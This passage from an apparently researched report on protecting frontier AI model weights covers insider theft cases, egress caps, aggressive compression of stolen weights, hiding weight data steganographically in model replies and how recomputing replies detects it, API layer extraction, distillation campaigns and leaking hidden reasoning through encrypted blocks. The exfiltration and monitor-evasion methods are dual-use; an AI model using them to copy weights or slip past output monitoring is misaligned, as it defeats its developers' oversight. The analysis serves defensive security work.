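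Two-party authorization inside Mistral wouldn't have prevented this, because the company had meant to give the customer the weights. A developer can reduce the risk by letting partners use a model without giving them its file, or by requiring them to protect the file as well as the developer would. Anthropic says partners that deploy its models must have equivalent controls, including role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access. Such a requirement is useful only if the developer checks that partners meet it.

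### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the company's AI infrastructure, not model weights. The documents covered Google's specialized AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files.

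Several of the controls described above would have done little to stop Ding. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to Google's own cloud service. An allowlist would normally permit such ordinary programs, and a Google network could hardly block Google's cloud. An access record identifies only the credential used, not who used it. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting a company he had founded.

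Least privilege became an issue at the trial. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents had been available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this as a defence, but if the claim was accurate, it helps explain how one engineer could collect so much. Google couldn't easily have hidden all of it, since the people who build a supercomputer have to know how its parts fit together. Few of those people need a copy of a model's weights, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to protect know-how than of how hard it is to protect weights.

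In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts each of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secrets convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

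Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). His sentence was longer than the standard range of zero to six months, but it is short given how much such information could be worth to a company building its own AI supercomputer. The prospect of prison may discourage some insiders, but probably not one who plans to leave for a country that won't extradite them.

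### How much inconvenience is worth it?

People who work in AI disagree about how much research a company should give up for security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centers off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, says he also doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September 2026 that nobody can simply unplug the network, because training requires many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments that use them.

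OpenAI's experience supports the claim that isolation is expensive. The company said in August that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused many kinds of work and examined each before letting it resume.

But OpenAI's experience also weakens the claim that isolation is impractical. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and resumed training on 1 October. The anonymous engineer had also called the problem tractable. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

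Adler was talking about a stricter measure, so this doesn't refute him. A company can cut its models off from the internet while its researchers still connect to the data center from their desks. Cutting off the researchers' connections too would close another route for a thief, but then everyone would have to move to Iowa.

The argument for tighter access is that small risks add up across people. If each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking them or losing a credential that a thief uses to steal them, the chance of at least one leak or theft in a year is about 2 percent with 20 people and about 63 percent with 1,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has published a reliable one, but the risk would grow in a similar way with other small figures.

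AI agents make broad access riskier still. If each of those 1,000 people lets ten agents work under their account, another 10,000 programs can copy the weights. Many of these agents would run on the same model, so the same trick could work on thousands of them, and thousands could share the same bad habit from training. A company can give its agents fewer permissions than the people they work for have, but it then has to manage those permissions separately, and the agents become less useful.

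The benefit of a good interface depends on how much research needs the weight file itself. If nearly all of it consists of running tests and reading answers, a company could cut the number of people with direct access to a few dozen without slowing research much. If much of it involves changing the weights or inspecting them in ways nobody anticipated, the same cut would slow the company down every day. AI companies could work out how much research needs the file from their own access records, but they haven't published the figures.

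## Can limits on outgoing data stop an intruder from removing the weights?

An intruder who can read the weights on a server still has to copy a very large file out of the network. A company can slow this down with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the protected network in a given time. With a tight enough cap, stealing a large model over the network could take months or years, which gives the company time to notice. But a thief can shrink the file first, or take it out by a route the cap doesn't cover.

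### Why size helps

Most secrets, such as a signing key or a customer list, are small enough to leave a network in seconds among millions of ordinary messages. A large model's weights take up a terabyte or more, while the server that runs the model mostly sends out text. If each answer is about four kilobytes, 2.5 million answers total ten gigabytes, or 1% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

A cap on outgoing data works even if the company doesn't know how the intruder got in. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), if only ten gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes through its cables, whatever flaw they used. The device that enforces the cap can also be far simpler than the servers behind it, because it only has to count outgoing data and block it once it reaches the limit.

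Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, sketches a strict version of these limits. The building would have a single entrance for people, power and data. The outgoing cable would be physically unable to carry data quickly, so sending out a full copy of the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. Several independent meters would watch the cable, some made by unusual manufacturing processes so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all.

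Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that such a scheme could cheaply stop all non-physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful extra defence.

### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs follows from one formula:

T = S / (c × B)

S is the size of the file, c is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and B is how much data the thief can send out each day without being noticed. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

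| Situation | Calculation (in gigabytes) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte model leaves at 10 gigabytes a day | 1,000 / 10 | 100 days |
| The thief first compresses it 16-fold | 1,000 / (16 × 10) | About 6 days |
| The company also cuts the usable bandwidth 200-fold | 1,000 / (16 × 0.05) | 1,250 days, or about three and a half years |

Ten gigabytes a day is a low rate, less than one megabit per second. The thief's traffic, B, can be much smaller than the cap, because customers' answers take up most of the permitted traffic and the thief has to hide the stolen data among them.

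A security team may not notice anything in six days. After three and a half years, the model will probably have lost most of its commercial value.

### How low can the cap go?

A company can't cap outgoing data below what its customers need. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day. If the cap allowed that much, a thief who could use all of it could remove a terabyte in two days.

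Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate much less than that. He reasoned that a developer who expects a model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. He concluded that a top model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, or at most a few orders of magnitude more. If the low end is right, all the text it ever sends out would be about as large as its weight file.

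A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the proposal, *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, objected that many conversations could each leak a little data. At 128 bytes per conversation, leaking a 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years with 10 million conversations a month, but about five months with a billion. According to the reply, a core assumption of the method is that the total output and the weights are similar in size.

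That assumption looks doubtful for a popular flagship model. At Altman's 2024 rate, OpenAI's models together wrote two trillion tokens in about two weeks, although much of that text came from cheaper models, which Greenblatt said would be harder to protect this way. The assumption is safer for a model a company uses mainly for its own research.

The company can also reduce how much data has to leave. Customers already have their own prompts, so the server doesn't need to send those back. The reasoning a model writes before answering can usually stay inside, and if the model drafts several answers, only the chosen one has to go out. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers who use the model heavily in a neighbouring facility with its own cap, so that most of their data never crosses the outer boundary.

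The remaining text compresses well. Greenblatt proposed keeping a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the capped link. Both copies predict each next token of the strong model's answer, and the server sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. Predictable words then require almost no data. He thought it plausible that this could shrink text a hundredfold.

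Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. Versions trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9 percent, which is about an elevenfold reduction but well short of a hundredfold. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced competition mathematics solutions to about 4 percent, though the user then receives a different text.

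Another experiment used a much stricter limit, under which the strong model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, could send out only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions about a problem. The weaker model, Claude Haiku, then revised its own solution. Of the problems that Haiku had first got wrong and Opus had got right, this corrected 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

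Much of the improvement came from Haiku rechecking its work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Haiku corrected 7.9 percent of these errors with Opus's help and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. A company might accept such a loss of quality for a model it considers too dangerous to serve any other way, but it would be unlikely to accept it for its main product.

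### What a thief gains by shrinking the file

Companies also compress models, because smaller models are cheaper to run, but seldom more than fourfold. Their servers use the compressed weights to compute every token, so restoring the weights has to be almost instant. A thief only has to restore them once and can spend days on it, which allows compression methods far too slow for a working service.

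The January 2026 study *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested a compression method that replaces small groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of typical groups, so that the file mostly stores positions in the list. This damages the model, which the thief then repairs with a short period of extra training. An earlier conference abstract by two of the same researchers, Brown and Mazeika, claimed 16-fold compression (*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*).

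The researchers tried it on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models normally use 16 bits per weight. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects where guessing earns about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | About 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | About 14-fold | 54.9 |
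| | 0.58 | About 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | About 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | About 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | About 11-fold | 48.5 |

The researchers describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression without reduced performance. The exam score supports this fairly well, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. The extra training used to repair the model took a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. A model with random weights given the same extra training did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

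The larger model fared worse, losing about half of its advantage over random guessing at 11-fold compression. This may be partly because its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's.

The researchers go further in the study's abstract, claiming 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The highest figure, 160-fold, is for Meta's Llama-3-70B. They measured how closely its restored weights matched the originals, but didn't run full tests of whether the model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by the same measure, which is a reason for concern about frontier models, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work after being compressed this much.

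The study also estimates how long stealing a GPT-4-sized model might take. It assumes the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. It also assumes the thief receives data through 200,000 accounts, each getting ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the text's volume carrying hidden data. The thief would then receive about 600 megabytes a day. Sending the full file would take about 6,000 days, while sending a file compressed 32-fold would take about 190. If the company had a one-in-1,000 chance of catching the thief each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

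All these inputs are rough guesses, and in the tests the method did not reach 32-fold without clear damage. The estimate also ignores that sending more hidden data would probably make detection more likely, and that compressing a huge model takes a lot of computing on servers the company is watching.

The type of output the model sends matters even more than compression. If each account also received one image a day, the thief could hide about 50 times as much data and remove the compressed file in under four days. The researchers therefore suggest putting image and voice generators on separate machines, with only a low-bandwidth link to the servers that hold the language model's weights.

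They tested two ways of making the weights themselves harder to steal. In the first, they trained a small model so that its weights resembled one another less, which made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. That would add less than a day to the six-day theft in the example above.

The second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief can mathematically convert the pieces back to a common form. Rebuilding one layer this way was easy, while relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence isn't enough on its own.

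### Checking that the replies are genuine

A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next word and picks among them at random. Someone who controls the server could replace those random picks with choices that encode pieces of the weights. The answers would look normal, but an accomplice with an account could recover the hidden data. Hiding information in harmless-looking material is called steganography.

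A company can block replies that contain long strings of numbers, or use a second model to flag text that is improbable overall, as *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposed in 2024. These simple filters catch only clumsy attempts, because a careful thief can write text that passes both.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose recomputing the replies instead. Their method depends on the fact that a server's random picks aren't truly random. The server calculates them from a starting number called a seed, so another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should make the same picks. The check works like this:

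1. The gateway between the users and the model's server records each prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server chooses some of these records at random.
3. It runs each reply through a trusted copy of the model. It can check all the tokens at once, which is several times faster than writing them one by one.
4. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick that token with that seed. It flags tokens that are too unlikely.

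Honest servers don't always produce the same output for the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. A server changes the order of its sums depending on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the server picks.

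The check has to allow for these near-ties, and a thief can hide data in them. The researchers calculated the most data a thief could hide this way by making perfect use of every token the check would accept. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot users and four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the reply's information capacity. This would make the theft at least 200 times slower, the factor used in the example above.

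The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as fewer than 1 in 100 in its abstract but 1 in 10,000 in its list of contributions. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were spread evenly, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a false alarm in about 5 percent of 500-token replies, and a rate of 1 in 100 would produce one in nearly all of them. At either rate, a company would have to look for patterns across many replies, and the researchers leave each company to decide how.

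The 200-fold figure also assumes that, without the check, the thief could choose every token freely, which would turn the replies into gibberish. In the compression study, the thief has to keep the text readable and can hide about five bits per word. Compared with that thief, the slowdown is closer to 45-fold, which is still a large gain. A real thief would probably fall short of the calculated maximum.

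Commercial services may be harder to check than the test systems. The researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times, and the replies diverged at about 5 percent of the points where they could have. With Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own equipment, they diverged at 0.2 percent. The more replies vary without tampering, the more data a thief could hide in them. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, though the researchers explain how they would extend the check to cover it.

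The company can check a random sample of replies. If a thief has tampered with 1 percent of all replies, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that was altered. The same check would reveal software faults that change a model's answers, which gives a company another reason to pay for it.

The check detects hidden data in replies but blocks it only if the company holds each reply until it passes. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the model from each, perhaps before anyone had read the first alert. A limit on outgoing data would slow this thief down whether or not anyone was watching. The check also reduces how much of the permitted traffic a patient thief can use to smuggle out the weights.

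### Tracing a copy that got out

The compression study found a third defence, a forensic watermark for tracing stolen weights, more promising than the two that change how the weights are stored. The company makes tiny changes to some of the weights in each copy to encode a label with that copy's time and place. If every server's copy has a different label, the company can tell from a leaked file which server to investigate. The researchers added a label in a tenth of a second on one GPU.

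The researchers then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the whole label without errors. This is a mild test, since the thief in the same study uses up to a billion tokens to repair a stolen model. The researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the label. Heavy compression may also damage the label, which consists of the kind of small differences between weights that compression discards. The watermark is worth adding because it takes few resources, but the evidence doesn't show that it would survive the theft the study describes.

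The company can also read the label only if it has a copy of the stolen weights. It can get one if the thief posts the file online, as happened with Mistral's leaked model, but not if a state runs the model in secret. If the thief sells access to the model, the company sees only the model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare many answers from an online service with those of a known model, to check whether the service runs the model it claims to. The company could try the same tests on a suspected copy, though further training by the thief would make the match less clear.

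### Ways out that the cap misses

A limit on the data leaving through a cable doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt's design therefore includes scanning people as they leave and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another.

The cap also has to cover every connection. Servers need links for maintenance, logging and backups, and OpenAI's tests in autumn 2026 showed how easily such services can provide a way onto the internet. If a thief already has an encrypted backup, no practical cap would stop them from sending out its 32-byte key.

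Recomputing the replies also requires an uncompromised verification server and complete records. A thief who controls the records could store the reply the model should have given while sending a different one. The thief must also be unable to predict which replies the company will check, choose the seeds, or signal in other ways, such as by varying the delay between messages. These conditions are demanding, but they concern a few machines that can be slow and almost completely isolated, which makes them easier to protect than thousands of busy servers.

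Outgoing data is harder to cap for training clusters because they regularly save large checkpoints. If the storage is in the same building, the company can cap the data leaving the cluster and storage together. If it trains one model at several sites, the sites must constantly exchange large updates. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose moving such large transfers onto encrypted drives, and they speculate that the sites could exchange updates this way once a day.

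An intruder can use a model without removing it by running it on the company's own chips. Greenblatt thinks this would be much less harmful than theft of the weights but could still cause huge problems. A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the answers it receives as an ordinary customer.

### Who uses these limits?

Little is public about how developers use these limits in practice. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company limits outgoing data but don't say how tightly. They also thank a colleague for insights from implementing their checking method "in real-world settings", but they don't name a company or give results. The published tests of the method cover only open models, none close to frontier size.

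To apply the formula to a real company, an outsider would need the size of its model, the cap on outgoing data and the share of that traffic a thief could use. The company could publish the first two without helping a thief much, since an intruder inside the network could probably measure both. Even the company would find the third harder to know, because it depends on how well its monitoring would catch a thief the company has never seen.

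## Can a model be copied through its public interface?

A limit on outgoing data can't stop a rival from asking a model questions and keeping the answers, because the service exists to answer questions. Unlike a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the answers, this rival doesn't need access to the server. In September 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting training material through more than 151 million such exchanges with Claude in three months.

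People use "model theft" for three things. A thief may copy the weight file, which gives them the model itself. Someone may calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, as researchers have done with a small part of two commercial models. Or a company may use distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The distilled model has its own weights, and its maker never needs to see the original's.

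### Calculating weights from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a layer of weights from commercial models through the API that customers used. They exploited the last step a language model performs before it picks a token.

By that point the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, *g*, called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

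scores = *W* × *g*

A language model calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It calculates them from a much smaller set of numbers, whose size is called the hidden width. One of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, calculates scores for 32,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. The table shows its weights and the scores it gives for three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

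| Token | Weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is two here, the same as the hidden width. For a real model, the outsider collects more lists than the hidden width could plausibly be and calculates their rank.

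Computers round their results, so real lists are never exact mixtures of one another. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a calculation that splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the size of each. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the sizes dropped sharply after the 2,047th pattern, so the estimated width was one too low.

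The same calculation reveals the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. In the example, an attacker can tell from the scores that C's weights are the sum of A's and B's, but can't work out the weights' values. Doubling the model's first column of weights and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the scores the same.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that showed customers every token's score. But OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores over many requests by changing which tokens ranked in the top five. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models.

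| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and afterwards deleted the data.

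This layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's first-generation LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, it would contain 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers before it, because the argument about rank fails when the model's earlier steps include operations other than multiplication and addition. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. A competitor might find the hidden width more interesting, since it often indicates a model's total size.

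OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested ways to do this, such as removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or refusing requests that both use logit bias and ask for probabilities. Refusing those requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not prevent it. All these changes also affect honest developers, some of whom use logit bias to keep a model's answers in a required format.

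### Learning from the answers

In distillation, which doesn't require any scores, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to answer in the same way. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, notes that most leading providers of closed models forbid outsiders from distilling them.

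The most sought-after outputs are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. A trace includes the approaches a model tried and abandoned, so another model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full traces and show customers summaries instead.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

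The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

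Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company to collect them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies usually went through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and pay with stolen cards, or use stolen API keys.

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords and police or military surveillance data. If the claim is right, confidential data went to an American company without the customers' knowledge.

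OpenAI has given a less detailed account. It told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, and in September it described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests and that OpenAI linked the core of the group to Moonshot. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts worked. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts.

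On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. All of them except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September account.

### What the accused say, and how strong the evidence is

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused the US of a double standard. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba didn't respond when the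 *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's accusation in June. None of these replies addresses the account numbers and dates that Anthropic gives.

Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its records are good evidence that somebody sent these requests. Identifying the senders is harder because proxy services mix the traffic of many customers. In February Anthropic said it had matched network addresses and details of the requests, and in DeepSeek's case had traced accounts to specific researchers. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check these claims. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

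Showing that the answers improved a particular model is even harder. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, but the heaviest traffic OpenAI recorded came on 24 and 25 July, too late to have helped train that release. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers at the time criticized the American claims about K3 for lacking evidence.

An August experiment offers some evidence independent of the accusers. Researchers obtained hidden reasoning from closed models, gave the first few words to several open models and compared their continuations with the original reasoning. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that, for some of the 90 questions, K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open model, Inkling, did not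 resemble Claude in this way. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could, for example, have learned from transcripts other people posted online.

### How hidden reasoning leaked

The researchers got the hidden reasoning through a weakness in how providers stored it. When a customer continues a conversation, the model may need its earlier reasoning. The provider avoids storing all of this reasoning itself by sending the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's program returns with the next message.

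The customer can't decrypt this copy of the reasoning, but the provider's models can read it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes passing a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker, more compliant model from the same company, which wrote it out. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attacker didn't have to break the encryption because the weaker model already had permission to read the data, as a stolen service account would.

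Honest users were at risk too. Programmers often post session logs online, including the encrypted blocks, without realizing that the reasoning inside may contain passwords or personal details that a stranger could have recovered.

All three companies changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. In August OpenAI stopped customers from passing reasoning to other models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint found a way around this the same month. A separate OpenAI feature compressed long conversations into an encrypted summary, and Xint could hide reasoning in such a summary and get older models to return it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint didn't train a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work doesn't show how much a competitor would have gained from it.

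### Defences and what they cost honest users

Providers can limit how many requests each account sends. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to match that volume. That is feasible, because Anthropic has seen one proxy network run more than 20,000 at once. The same limit would make the service useless to many programmers, whose coding agents can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

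Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic can require an account's owner to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Honest customers whose traffic looks unusual have to hand over personal documents or lose access. The checks are also less useful when a proxy service has a key stolen from a real company.

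Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a careful data analysis from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods. Any one of those requests would look ordinary. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that by October, Anthropic's measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of less than 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to single requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

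Anthropic now stops new API accounts from editing the messages that come before a model's hidden reasoning in a conversation, to make that reasoning harder to extract. With OpenAI's newest models, the API discards the reasoning if the customer changes an earlier message, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. Developers who edit earlier messages for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, may now get worse answers or have to start again.

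OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 requests OpenAI counted in July, the attackers would have recovered about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives a smaller drop, from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, for attempts to recover reasoning about the current request. Both results come from OpenAI's own automated attacks, and outsiders may think of others, as Xint's discovery shows.

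Hiding the reasoning has drawbacks for customers even when it prevents copying. They pay for text they can't read, and when an answer is wrong, a summary may not show where the model made its mistake.

These measures can't do much about saved conversations from accounts that look normal to the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers can buy transcripts from legitimate accounts, which makes distillation hard to stop entirely.

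### How close is a distilled model to a stolen one?

Somebody who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those that nobody has thought to test. A distilled model learns mainly from the examples it is trained on, and distillation also requires a capable model to start from. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. Alibaba would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers.

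Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can make similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

A partial copy can still be dangerous. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training examples contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves other abilities too. The teacher model's safeguards don't carry over to the student, so the student's developer has to add new ones.

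To test how much the hidden reasoning adds, OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other only on what a customer sees, including summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first copy usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and with less computing power the second copy did better. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow distillation, but a student can apparently still learn much of the teacher's ability from its ordinary output.

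### Is "theft" the right word?

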